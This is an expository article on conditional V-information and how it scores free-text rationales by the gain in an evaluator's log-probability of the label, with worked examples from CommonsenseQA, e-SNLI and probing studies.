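# Conditional V-information as a measure of how much a rationale helps a model predict the label

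## Rationales, labels and prediction as a test of usefulness

Conditional V-information is a measure from information theory of how much a piece of text helps a given class of models predict something, beyond what the rest of their input provides. Researchers in natural language processing use it to score rationales, the written explanations that people and language models give for an answer. If a rationale contains information relevant to the answer, a model given the rationale should predict the answer better than a model without it. Researchers can measure this improvement over thousands of examples without asking people to judge the rationales.

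A free-text rationale is an explanation in ordinary sentences, while an extractive rationale is a selection of words from the input. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) explains why extractive rationales fall short on questions that need outside knowledge. One of its examples asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends. The answer is "have fun", which depends on knowing that a hamburger with friends usually means a good time. This isn't in the question, so highlighting words can't supply it, and the rationale has to include it as free text.

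### One question and three rationales

CommonsenseQA is a collection of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. One of them reads "Where is a frisbee in play likely to be?" and offers five options: outside, park, roof, tree and air. The correct answer is "air". The question is the input, the answer is the label, and each of these texts could serve as a rationale:

- an informative rationale: "A frisbee is a concave plastic disc designed for skimming through the air."
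- a restatement: "A frisbee in play is likely to be in the air."
- a rationale for another answer: "Frisbees often get stuck in branches after a high throw."

The informative rationale is the opening of an explanation that a human annotator wrote for *Explanations for CommonsenseQA* (Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues, 2021). The other two are invented, but both types occur in practice. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) calls a restatement a vacuous rationale, because it joins the question to the answer without adding anything, and notes that language models often produce them. People also write rationales for the wrong option. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) includes one for a question about when people buy more products. The answer is "economic boom", but the whole rationale is "being able to use", which is one of the wrong options.

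### The datasets

Five datasets recur in this research. One is CoS-E (Common Sense Explanations), which Rajani, McCann and colleagues introduced in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (2019). They paid crowdworkers to explain the answers to CommonsenseQA questions. For the frisbee question, the worker wrote "A frisbee floats on air." Each question has three options in version 1.0 and five in version 1.11.

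ECQA, the dataset of Aggarwal and colleagues, provides fuller explanations for the same five-option questions, including why the wrong options are wrong. Its explanations average 49.5 words, compared with 6.8 in CoS-E. Three judges compared the two sets on 100 questions and preferred ECQA overall in 92% of cases.

e-SNLI, from Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, asks whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", and the rationale points out that holding a stick takes hands.

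QuaRTz has 3,864 two-option questions about how one quantity changes with another, such as what happens to a city's air quality when it produces more pollutants. Tafjord, Gardner and colleagues (2019) paired each question with a general sentence, in this case "More pollutants mean poorer air quality". Chen and colleagues treat that sentence as the rationale. The rationale is unusual because the sentence came first and crowdworkers wrote the question to fit it.

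StrategyQA is a dataset of true-or-false questions that require facts about more than one thing. For example, whether Aristotle used a laptop depends on when he lived and when laptops appeared. The instructions to human raters in *RORA* (2024), a later paper on scoring rationales, describe such questions as needing "a combination of knowledge about different entities".

### Why overlap with a human text is a poor test

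Researchers used to grade generated rationales mainly by comparing them with human-written ones. BLEU, the most common score for this, counts the runs of words that two texts share. The frisbee question shows that this overlap can be a poor guide to whether a rationale supports the label. The CoS-E and ECQA explanations both come from people and both support "air", yet they have little in common beyond "a frisbee" and "air". Changing one word of the informative rationale, so that the disc skims through the trees, preserves nearly all the overlap but removes the support for "air".

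Camburu and colleagues trained a model to answer e-SNLI questions and explain its answers. Its explanations reached a BLEU score of 22.40 against two human references, close to the 22.51 that a third human explanation reached against the same references. But when the team read the outputs for the first 100 test examples, they found that the model had the right label in 80 of them and that only 34.68% of its explanations for those 80 were correct.

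Scores that look past exact wording do a little better. *e-ViL* (Kayser et al., 2021) compared ten automatic scores with human ratings of 3,566 generated explanations, all for questions about images. The highest correlation was 0.293, for BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the words of two texts by meaning. Part of the problem is that one answer can have several good explanations. If the question is whether a girl is happy, "she has a big smile on her face" and "her team just scored a goal" both justify "yes". On ECQA, *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022) reports that a noticeable share of explanations had low BLEU scores even though human raters approved them. The models in these experiments are old, but a better model would not fix the problem, which lies in how the explanations are scored.

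Hase and colleagues add a different kind of objection. If the human label is "air" and a model answers "tree", the model's explanation will get a higher BLEU score by arguing for "air", even though that contradicts the model's own answer.

### Predicting with and without the rationale

The alternative drops the reference text. A separate model, the evaluator, predicts the label from the input alone and again from the input together with the rationale. Chen and colleagues write the usefulness of a rationale R for an input X as a difference:

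usefulness of R = performance given X and R − performance given X

The subtraction matters because an evaluator can often guess the label from the question. In the experiments of Rajani and colleagues, BERT, a language model from 2018, answered 63.8% of CommonsenseQA questions correctly without explanations and 89.8% with human explanations in both training and testing. Only the 26-point difference can be attributed to the explanations. Even that gain should be interpreted with care, since the people who wrote the explanations had seen the correct answer, and 58% of the explanations contain it. An evaluator can gain a lot from a text that simply gives the label away, a problem known as label leakage.

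A rationale's usefulness also depends on the reader. On QuaRTz, a BERT model with extra training on exam questions scored 68.8% from the question alone and 79.8% with the matching sentence. People given the same sentences scored 95.0%. They also had their own knowledge to draw on, but the sentences probably contained more information than BERT could use.

Both predictions have to be made on held-out data, meaning examples the evaluator was not trained on. An evaluator that had memorised its training answers would get them right with or without the rationale, so the gain would be zero. For ECQA, Chen and colleagues trained on 7,598 examples and tested on 2,194 others.

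The evaluator can predict either the gold label, which is the dataset's correct answer, or the predicted label, which is the explained model's answer. The two matched in 80 of the 100 examples that Camburu and colleagues read. When they differ, the choice of label can change whether a rationale counts as helpful. If a model answers "tree" and offers the rationale about branches, that rationale makes the gold label, "air", harder to predict and the model's answer easier to predict. Hase and colleagues use predicted labels because they want to learn about the model. They call the evaluator a simulator because it is meant to reproduce another model's answers. Wiegreffe and colleagues use gold labels because the heavy noise they added to their models' inputs often made the outputs too garbled to simulate.

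### Useful, plausible and faithful

A rationale may help an evaluator without being convincing, and even a convincing rationale may not reflect how the model that produced it reasoned. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still uses both terms and stresses that a plausible explanation may or may not be correct.

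A model that always picks the last option would answer "air" to the frisbee question. If it offered the informative rationale, the text would be plausible and would help an evaluator predict "air", but it would be unfaithful, because the model would not have used facts about plastic discs to choose its answer. The rationale "The model picks the last option" would be faithful and would let an observer predict the model's answer exactly, but it would give no reason to think "air" is correct.

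Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its decisions by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with nicer-looking explanations, and their decisions improve. The explanations are useful even though none of them accurately describes what the system did. The stakes are higher when a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's real reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting.

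Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use gold labels, because a method has to explain a model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. A gain in predicting gold labels is therefore no evidence of faithfulness. Predicting the model's own answers comes closer to testing it. Under one assumption they find in the literature, an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to a different decision from the model's, so failing this test counts against a rationale. Passing is much weaker evidence, as the example of the model that picks the last option shows.

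Plausibility and faithfulness may still tend to go together. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between them on e-SNLI and one other dataset, with GPT-4o judging plausibility, but the sample was small and the paper itself urges caution. There is also no agreed measure of faithfulness with which to test this. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary across tasks and models.

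### Log-probability, entropy, bits and nats

Accuracy records only whether the evaluator's top choice was right, but the evaluator gives a probability for every option. Suppose that from the frisbee question alone it gives "air" 0.40, "outside" 0.30, "park" 0.15, "tree" 0.10 and "roof" 0.05. The informative rationale then raises "air" to 0.80. Accuracy does not change, because "air" was already the top choice.

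The log-probability of the label does change, rising by 0.693 from −0.916 (the natural logarithm of 0.40) to −0.223 (the natural logarithm of 0.80). Log-probability is zero when the evaluator is certain of the label, and it falls without limit as the probability approaches zero (at 0.01 it is −4.605). Doubling the probability always adds 0.693, whether from 0.05 to 0.10 or from 0.40 to 0.80.

Natural logarithms give conditional V-information in nats, and base-2 logarithms give it in bits. Doubling the probability the model assigns to the correct label adds one bit, or about 0.693 nats.

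Cross-entropy is the average negative log-probability of the correct label, and lower is better. If an evaluator assigns probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 to the correct labels of three examples, the negative log-probabilities are 0.223, 0.693 and 2.303, and their mean is 1.073 nats, or 1.55 bits. The third example accounts for more than two thirds of the total.

Entropy measures the uncertainty in the label itself. If label y occurs with frequency p(y) and the evaluator gives it probability q(y), then

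entropy = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

cross-entropy = −Σ p(y) log q(y)

Take a two-option task in which option A is correct three times out of four. The entropy is 0.562 nats. An evaluator that always gives A a probability of 0.5 has a cross-entropy of 0.693 nats, and one that always gives A 0.9 has 0.655. Only an evaluator that always gives A 0.75 reaches 0.562, and getting lower requires information that distinguishes the examples, such as a rationale. Conditional V-information makes this kind of comparison for a restricted set of predictors. When all options are equally likely, the entropy is 0.693 nats (1 bit) for two options, 1.099 nats (1.58 bits) for three and 1.609 nats (2.32 bits) for five.

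With invented but reasonable probabilities, the frisbee rationales come out like this:

| What the evaluator reads | Probability of "air" | Log-probability (nats) | Change (nats) | Change (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.40 | −0.916 | | |
| Question and informative rationale | 0.80 | −0.223 | +0.693 | +1.00 |
| Question and restatement | 0.95 | −0.051 | +0.865 | +1.25 |
| Question and rationale for "tree" | 0.10 | −2.303 | −1.386 | −2.00 |

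The rationale for "tree" correctly gets a negative score. But the restatement scores higher than the informative rationale, although it gives no information about frisbees. When the baseline is the question alone, a text that states the answer is hard to outscore, so the choice of baseline (what the evaluator sees without the rationale) matters as much as the choice between accuracy and log-probability.

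## Conditional V-information

The gain from a rationale depends on the evaluator, so conditional V-information fixes the set of allowed prediction functions in advance and uses the best of them.

### Shannon information and the encrypted message

Classical information theory has a measure that involves no particular reader. Claude Shannon's mutual information is the fall in the entropy of a label Y when a text X becomes available:

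I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

H(Y|X) is the average entropy of Y that remains once X is known. If Y is equally likely to be yes or no and X determines it, the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0, so the mutual information is 1 bit. For a second text R, the conditional mutual information is I(R;Y|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,R), the further drop in entropy when R is also known.

These entropies use the true probability of each label given each text, no matter how hard that probability is to compute. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use an opponent's intercepted encrypted messages to illustrate why this is a problem. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt them, but they are nearly useless to an analyst without the key.

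The example requires a cipher that enough computation can break. According to the textbook *Cryptography*, most ciphers in use are of this kind, but some are unconditionally secure, meaning that even infinite computing power could not break them. A message encrypted with such a cipher provides no information about its contents, either by Shannon's measure or to the analyst.

Shannon's measure assumes a reader with unlimited computation, and under that assumption almost no rationale could help predict the label. Suppose a language model writes a rationale after reading only the question. The text depends only on the question, the model's fixed weights and some random sampling, so it is independent of the label once the question is known. Its conditional mutual information with the label is therefore exactly zero, whatever it contains. The same is true of a rationale by a human annotator who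 has seen the answer, if the question has one definite answer, because a reader with unlimited computation would already know it.

### Predictive families and V-entropy

Xu and colleagues replace the unlimited reader with a predictive family, a set V of functions. Each function f takes an input x, or the symbol ∅ for no input, and returns a probability for every label. They write f[x](y) for the probability that f assigns to label y given x. V might contain all log-linear models over word counts, or all the functions that one neural network can compute with different weights.

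The set must also satisfy optional ignorance, which means that a predictor is always free to ignore its input. If some member of V ever returns a distribution P, V must contain a member that returns P for every input and for ∅. Neural networks usually qualify, because setting the input weights to zero makes them ignore the input. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) note in *Data Checklist* that most neural models qualify if fine-tuning freezes none of their parameters.

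V-entropy is the lowest expected negative log-probability that the family allows:

H_V(Y) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[∅](Y)]

H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[X](Y)]

E is the average over the distribution of examples. The infimum (inf) is the level that members of V can approach as closely as one likes, even if none of them reaches it. V-information is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

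If V contains every possible function, the best one returns the true probabilities, and V-information equals mutual information. Removing functions from V can't improve its best predictions, so it never lowers a V-entropy. For example, on a two-option task, if the only function in V always gives each option a probability of 50%, the V-entropy is 1 bit, even if one label is much more common than the other.

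In another special case, where the predictors are linear and their errors are normally distributed with a fixed variance, V-information equals the variance of Y multiplied by R², the share of that variance that a linear regression explains.

### The conditional form

A rationale comes on top of a question, so the definition has to cover two sources. Xu and colleagues allow for one. Extending their version is awkward, because each source needs its own "no input" symbol and the conditions multiply with every combination of missing sources. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, avoid this by always giving the predictor both slots and filling an empty one with a constant. If r₀ is the constant that stands in for a missing rationale, then

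H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[X, r₀](Y)]

H_V(Y|X,R) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[X, R](Y)]

I_V(R→Y|X) = H_V(Y|X) − H_V(Y|X,R)

The last line is conditional V-information. Optional ignorance now means that for every f in V there is an f′ in V with f′[x, r] = f[x, r₀] for all x and r, so the choice of the constant r₀ makes no difference. Each entropy has its own infimum, so the best predictor with the rationale and the best one without it are usually different functions.

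The baseline is whatever appears to the right of the bar. Here it is the question, but it can be anything. *When Does Text Inform?* (2026) uses a numerical time series as the baseline to measure how much an accompanying text adds to a forecast.

### The chain rule

The V-information of the question and the conditional V-information of the rationale add up to what the two provide together:

I_V(X→Y) + I_V(R→Y|X)
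= [H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)] + [H_V(Y|X) − H_V(Y|X,R)]
= H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X,R)
= I_V(X,R→Y)

The middle terms cancel. Suppose a five-option task starts with a V-entropy of 2.32 bits, the question lowers it to 1.40, and the rationale lowers it further to 0.60. The question contributes 0.92 bits, the rationale 0.80, and the two together 1.72. A rule of the same form holds for Shannon's measure, and *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) derives it from the chain rule for entropies. The V version follows from the cancellation alone, provided all the terms use the same family.

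The gain from a rationale of several sentences splits up in the same way. The gain from the first sentence given the question, plus the gain from the second given the question and the first, and so on, equals the gain from the whole rationale. The order in which the sentences are added changes each one's share but not the total. If two sentences make the same point, the gain counts toward the one added first.

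Figures from Zhang and colleagues allow a rough check. Their dataset consists of tweets that annotators labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. For the language model DistilGPT2, the full tweets had 0.649 bits of V-information about the label, and a list of offensive words in them had 0.563 bits. If repeating those words beside the tweet adds nothing, then by the chain rule the rest of the tweet adds 0.086 bits. This is consistent with their finding that the rest of the tweet passes their test for extra information at a threshold of 0.01 bits but fails at 0.1 bits.

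### Why the gain is never negative

Take any f in V and use it without the rationale, so that it sees X and the constant r₀. By optional ignorance, V also contains an f′ that reads the real rationale and returns exactly what f returned without it. The expected loss of f′ with the rationale equals the expected loss of f without it. Every loss that V can reach without the rationale is therefore also within reach when the rationale is present, and the infimum with the rationale cannot be higher:

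H_V(Y|X,R) ≤ H_V(Y|X), so I_V(R→Y|X) ≥ 0

The proof uses optional ignorance once, to guarantee that f′ exists. Hewitt and colleagues describe a family for which f′ does not exist, consisting of neural networks with a frozen first layer that mixes the two sources. For example, let X be a fair bit, let the label equal X, and let R be an unrelated fair bit. The frozen layer adds the two bits, and the rest of the network receives only the sum. With R held at 0, the sum is X and the label is certain. With the real R, half of the time the sum is 1, and the label could then be 0 or 1. The entropy rises from 0 to 0.5 bits, so the gain from R is −0.5 bits.

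Conditional V-information is guaranteed to be non-negative only when it is averaged over all examples and computed with the best member of V. The gain on a single example can be negative, as with the rationale for "tree", and an estimate from limited data can also fall slightly below zero.

It also means that bad rationales can have a positive score. In a two-option task where every rationale supports the wrong option, the best member of V picks the other one. If the two options are equally likely given the question alone, the gain is a full bit. With five equally likely options and rationales that always support a random wrong one, ruling that option out gives a gain of log₂(5/4), or 0.32 bits. Conditional V-information measures how well a predictor could use the rationale after learning how such rationales relate to the labels, not whether the rationale supports the label.

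### The best predictor and the one at hand

Because of the infimum, the measure also doesn't depend on how any actual model behaves. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes two systems that receive a signal which fully determines a yes-or-no outcome. One system uses the signal and is always right, while the other is wrong half the time. Relative to a shared family that includes the correct predictor, the signal has 1 bit of V-information in both cases.

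Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, object that a computational limit on the family V restricts only the computation used to run a predictor, not to train it. Finding the best predictor in the family may therefore take infinite data or infinite computing time. They prefer a single limit on the total computation used for training and running.

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, raise the related objection that V-information is the same whether the reader has seen ten examples or ten million. Their alternative, Bayesian mutual information, updates a reader's prior beliefs on the available examples and then measures the gain against the true distribution. This gain can be negative. In one of their examples, a signal has nothing to do with the label, but the reader expects the two to match. With two options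 and no data, the reader gives the matching option a probability of 2/3. Its expected loss is 1.085 bits, against 1 bit for a reader that ignores the signal, so the gain is −0.085 bits. Under some technical conditions, Bayesian mutual information converges to V-information as the data grow.

Hewitt and colleagues openly accept this limitation because they want to know how well any function in the family can predict, however many examples it takes to find it. For rationales, V-information is suited to measuring what the text makes available to a well-trained evaluator, but it is less informative about a reader who meets this kind of rationale for the first time. Xu and colleagues prove that an estimate of V-information from finite data is close to the true value when the family is simple enough.

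### How computation creates usable information

Shannon's theory includes a theorem called the data processing inequality. If t is any function, then I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y), so processing a text can never increase its information about a label. V-information breaks this rule. In Xu and colleagues' example, X is a text encrypted with the RSA cipher, t is decryption, and V is a class of language-processing functions. Then

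I_V(t(X)→Y) > I_V(X→Y) ≈ 0

The plaintext and the ciphertext determine each other, so they carry equal Shannon information. But the functions in V cannot decrypt the ciphertext, so they can use more information from the plaintext, where that work is already done. Zhang and colleagues prefer to say that processing makes existing information more usable without creating any, which describes the same inequality.

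This is why a rationale can score above zero even if its author knew only the question. The author has looked up a fact or worked out a step, and the evaluator gets the result without repeating the work. Processing can also make text harder to use. Finzi and colleagues prove that a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long random-looking string, greatly increases the entropy for any observer with limited computing time, although the program adds no randomness.

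Xu and colleagues showed the difference using 20-frame video clips of two handwritten digits moving by fixed rules. Because the rules are fixed, every pair of frames has the same Shannon mutual information, so this measure can't reveal the order of the frames. When they limited V to one type of image-prediction network, they found that nearby frames predicted each other better than distant ones, and they could recover the order of frames less than nine steps apart.

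A score can also change with the predictive family. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues trained features of data about people to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from one class of neural networks. The features generally hid it well from that class, but other classes could still extract it. Similarly, a rationale with a gain of zero for one evaluator may be useful to another.

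### Asymmetry

Mutual information is symmetric, so X has as much information about Y as Y has about X. V-information can be asymmetric, because predicting Y from X may take less computation than predicting X from Y. Modern cryptography assumes that some functions are one-way, meaning a computer can evaluate them quickly but not reverse them quickly. If h is a one-way function and V contains every function computable in polynomial time, then I_V(X→h(X)) is far larger than I_V(h(X)→X).

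Finzi and colleagues observed this kind of gap in trained networks. They used a cellular automaton, a row of binary cells that changes step by step according to a fixed rule, and chose a rule that researchers believe is hard to reverse. A network learned to predict the later state from the earlier one as well as Shannon entropy allows, but it remained measurably worse at predicting the earlier state from the later one. Chess games showed a similar effect. Networks that saw the final board before predicting the moves did worse overall than networks that saw the moves first, except at small computing budgets, where the gap disappeared.

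The arrow in I_V(R→Y|X) indicates that the rationale is used to predict the label. The value does not guarantee anything about predicting the rationale from the label. The chain rule is limited in the same way. It divides the information among sources that all predict one label, but does not allow a source and the label to be swapped.

### Subtracting a baseline or conditioning on it

There are two ways to compare a rationale with the question. One is to score the rationale alone and subtract the score of the question alone. The other is to give the evaluator both texts and subtract the score of the question:

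subtracting: I_V(R→Y) − I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|X) − H_V(Y|R)

conditioning: I_V(R→Y|X) = H_V(Y|X) − H_V(Y|X,R)

Hewitt and colleagues introduced the second method for probing, in which researchers train a small classifier on a language model's internal representations to find out what it can predict from them, commonly a word's part of speech. Their baseline was the model's first layer, which represents each word the same way in every sentence. This layer already predicts part of speech well, because most words have one usual part of speech. If a later layer contained only whether an ambiguous word such as "play" is a noun or a verb in the sentence, it would predict worse than the baseline on its own, because ambiguous words are fairly rare. Subtracting the baseline's performance from this layer's would give a negative score, even though the layer provides exactly the information the baseline lacks.

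Their results for RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 with twelve layers above the first, show how much this can matter. All figures are in bits of V-information about part of speech, for log-linear classifiers:

| Method | Layer 4 | Layer 12 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the baseline | 0.219 | 0.175 | −0.044 |
| Conditioning on the baseline | 0.226 | 0.219 | −0.007 |

Part-of-speech information falls by a fifth between the two layers when measured by subtraction, but hardly at all when measured by conditioning. The later layers lose information that the first layer already provided and keep information drawn from context. However, Hewitt and colleagues found the same trends with both methods for sentiment and for the names of people and places.

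The difference between the two scores has a simple form:

conditioning − subtracting = H_V(Y|R) − H_V(Y|X,R) = I_V(X→Y|R)

This quantity is what the question adds to the rationale, and it is never negative. Subtraction therefore lowers a rationale's score for everything in the question that the rationale doesn't repeat. The informative frisbee rationale leaves out the five options and the question of where the frisbee is, so it would lose points for both omissions. Chen and colleagues' definition of usefulness avoids this penalty by including the question in both of the terms it subtracts.

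### Two test cases

If the rationale R is a copy of the question X, an evaluator that sees only R can predict the label Y as well as one that sees only X, so I_V(R→Y) may be large. But the conditional gain is zero as long as no member of V predicts better from two copies of X than the best member does from one.

Real language models may not meet that condition. Many process text from left to right, so they process the early words of a prompt without access to the later ones. If the prompt is repeated, every word in the second copy can draw on the whole prompt. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, repeated the entire prompt for seven models that answered without reasoning first. Accuracy rose significantly in 47 of 70 comparisons and fell significantly in none. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21.33% to 97.33% on an artificial task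 that involved finding the 25th name in a list of 50. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help.

*Asking Again and Again* (2024) found no significant improvement from repeating only the question, so the effect depends on what the copy contains. Both experiments measured the accuracy of ready-made models, not the best log-probability in a family, but they suggest that part of a measured gain could come from rereading. Researchers can check for this by scoring a copy of the question as if it were a rationale.

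A rationale that gives no information about the label on its own can still determine it when combined with the input. Let the input X and the rationale R be independent fair bits, and let the label Y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Knowing only X or only R leaves Y at 50–50, but knowing both determines it. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) uses this as its model of synergy, where two sources together provide information that neither provides alone. By Shannon's measure, I(R;Y) = 0 and I(R;Y|X) = 1 bit.

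A neural network with one hidden layer can extract the whole bit of information. One hidden unit can compute h₁ = max(0, x + r) and another h₂ = max(0, x + r − 1). Then h₁ − 2h₂ is 1 when exactly one of x and r is 1, and 0 otherwise. Increasing the output weights brings the probability of the correct label arbitrarily close to 1, so H_V(Y|X,R) = 0 and the conditional gain is 1 bit.

A log-linear model gains nothing from r. It gives Y = 1 the probability σ(a + bx + cr), where σ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When a, b and c are all zero, every prediction is 0.5 and the loss is 1 bit. The slopes of the loss in a, b and c are then the averages of (0.5 − y), (0.5 − y)x and (0.5 − y)r. All three are zero, because Y is 1 in half of all cases, in half of the cases with x = 1 and in half of those with r = 1. The loss is convex (bowl-shaped), so 1 bit is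 its minimum.

In a variation that reverses the roles of the two families, the question contains both bits, x₁ and x₂, the label is still their exclusive-or, and the rationale gives the product x₁x₂. The product is an intermediate step that follows from the question, so the rationale's Shannon gain is zero. But the label equals x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, a weighted sum that a log-linear model can use once it has the product, so the log-linear model gains 1 bit. The network with a hidden layer gains nothing because it could already solve the problem.

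| Question | Rationale | Family | Rationale alone (bits) | Subtracting (bits) | Conditioning (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bit, equal to the label | Copy of the bit | Either | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One of two bits | The other bit | Hidden layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One of two bits | The other bit | Log-linear | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both bits | Their product | Hidden layer | 0.31 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Both bits | Their product | Log-linear | 0.31 | 0.31 | 1 |

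Subtraction scores both the useless copy and the essential second bit as zero, while conditioning gives them different scores if the family can compute exclusive-or. The table also shows that a more powerful evaluator can raise or lower the gain, because it may be able to use a rationale that a weaker one cannot, or it may be able to predict the label without the rationale.

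## Estimating the gain with two evaluators

V-entropy depends on the best predictor in a family and on the true distribution of examples. Researchers have neither, so they train a model to approximate the best predictor and average over held-out examples to approximate the distribution. Conditional V-information is the difference between two V-entropies, so estimating it requires two trained models.

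### The procedure

1. Divide the examples into a training set and a held-out set.
2. Train the baseline evaluator, g, to predict the label Y from the question X alone.
3. Starting again from the same initial model, train a second evaluator, g′, to predict Y from X and the rationale R together.
4. For each held-out example, record the log-probability that each evaluator gives the label.
5. Subtract the log-probability under g from the log-probability under g′, and average over the n held-out examples.

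entropy gain = (1/n) Σ (log g′[xᵢ, rᵢ](yᵢ) − log g[xᵢ, r₀](yᵢ))

As before, r₀ is the constant that stands in for a missing rationale. Both evaluators train on cross-entropy, and V-entropy is defined as the infimum of expected cross-entropy, so training is a search for that infimum.

Hewitt and colleagues worked with lists of numbers and filled the empty slot with zeros. Text is simpler because the inputs can be joined end to end without changing the model, as long as the result fits within its input limit. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022) do this in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, using the tweets labelled for hate speech. For BERT, the words in a tweet that appear on a list of 50 offensive terms had 0.490 bits of V-information about the label. When both evaluators also received the tweet's sentiment (positive, negative or neutral), the words still added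 0.482 bits, so they do not predict the label through sentiment.

The two evaluators should differ only in their input. If g′ is larger or trained for longer, part of the measured gain comes from the model and not from the rationale. Training only g′ and deleting the rationale at test time takes less compute, but g′ was never trained to answer from the question alone. Its predictions without the rationale will probably be worse than those of g, which makes the measured gain too high. Ethayarajh and colleagues use this shortcut in one analysis of the effect of deleting single words, because they would otherwise have to train a new model for each word.

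### Four questions

Suppose the held-out set has four questions, and the evaluators give the correct labels these probabilities:

| Question | Without the rationale | With the rationale | Gain (nats) | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.405 | 0.585 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.575 | 0.830 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.65 | −0.074 | −0.107 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.288 | 0.415 |
| Mean | | | 0.299 | 0.431 |

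Averaging before subtracting gives the same result. The estimated V-entropy is 0.7175 nats without the rationales and 0.4189 nats with them, a difference of 0.2986. Since e^0.2986 is about 1.35, the rationales multiply the probability of the correct label by a geometric average of about 1.35.

Four questions are far too few to estimate the gain precisely. The standard error of the mean, which indicates how much the mean would vary with a different sample of questions, is 0.138 nats, nearly half of the gain. With the same spread over the 2,194 ECQA test examples that Chen and colleagues used, it would be 0.006 nats. That figure does not include the variation from retraining the evaluators with different random seeds.

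### Scores for single examples

Each row of the table contains an estimate of a pointwise score. Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced this score as pointwise V-information, or PVI, to measure how easy a single example is for a model. In their version the baseline evaluator receives no input at all:

PVI(x→y) = log g′[x](y) − log g[∅](y)

For a rationale, both terms include the question:

PVI(r→y|x) = log g′[x, r](y) − log g[x, r₀](y)

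In the exact definition, g and g′ are each the best member of V for their input. The conditional V-information is then the average of the pointwise scores over the whole distribution, and it is never negative.

The score for a single example can be negative because g′ is the best predictor on average, not on every example. For example, a task might have two options, a question that gives no clue to the answer, and a rationale that supports the correct option nine times out of ten. If nothing distinguishes the misleading rationales from the others, the best predictor gives the supported option a probability of 0.9. It gains 0.85 bits on each of nine examples and loses 2.32 bits on the tenth, for an average gain of 0.53 bits. A more cautious predictor would lose less on the tenth example but do worse on average.

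Wrong labels also produce negative scores. SNLI, the set of sentence pairs to which e-SNLI adds explanations, wrongly labels the pair "An Asian woman dressed in a colorful outfit laughing" and "The woman is not laughing" as entailment. The pair's score for BERT is −7.9 bits. The three labels are about equally common, so the baseline evaluator gives each a probability of about one third, and the text lowers the probability of "entailment" to about 0.14%. A prediction can still be correct when the score is negative. On question 3 in the table, the correct label has a probability of 0.65 with the rationale.

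A pointwise score also depends on the population the example comes from. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that the review "That was great!" should score differently among restaurant reviews than among film reviews. For the same reason, the mean score over a subset is not the V-information of that subset. An evaluator trained only on entailment pairs would always predict entailment, so the text would add nothing and the V-information would be zero. But with BERT trained on all of SNLI, the entailment pairs had a mean score of 1.188 bits.

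These scores are fairly stable when the input contains a lot of usable information. On SNLI, scores from different models correlated above 0.80, and so did scores from four training runs of BERT. On CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, the correlations between models were only 0.40 to 0.65. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute this to the smaller amount of usable information in CoLA. If a set of rationales has a small average gain, the scores of individual rationales are probably noisy too.

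### Why an estimated average can fall below zero

A trained evaluator is rarely the best member of its family. Let ε_X be the amount by which the expected loss of g exceeds H_V(Y|X), and let ε_XR be the amount by which the expected loss of g′ exceeds H_V(Y|X,R). Neither can be negative. Apart from sampling error,

estimated gain = I_V(R→Y|X) + ε_X − ε_XR

Shortfalls of equal size cancel. But if the true gain is 0.05 bits, ε_X is 0.10 and ε_XR is 0.20, the estimate is −0.05 bits. This can easily happen with rationales, because g′ has a longer input to learn from and more accidental patterns to pick up. A poorly trained baseline evaluator can instead make the estimate too large. The estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true gain.

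When the true gain is close to zero, small negative estimates are normal. In SNLI, several pairs with different labels can share the same first sentence, so the first sentence alone gives almost no information about the label. BERT's mean scores from that sentence alone were 0.032 bits for entailment and −0.016 bits each for neutral and contradiction.

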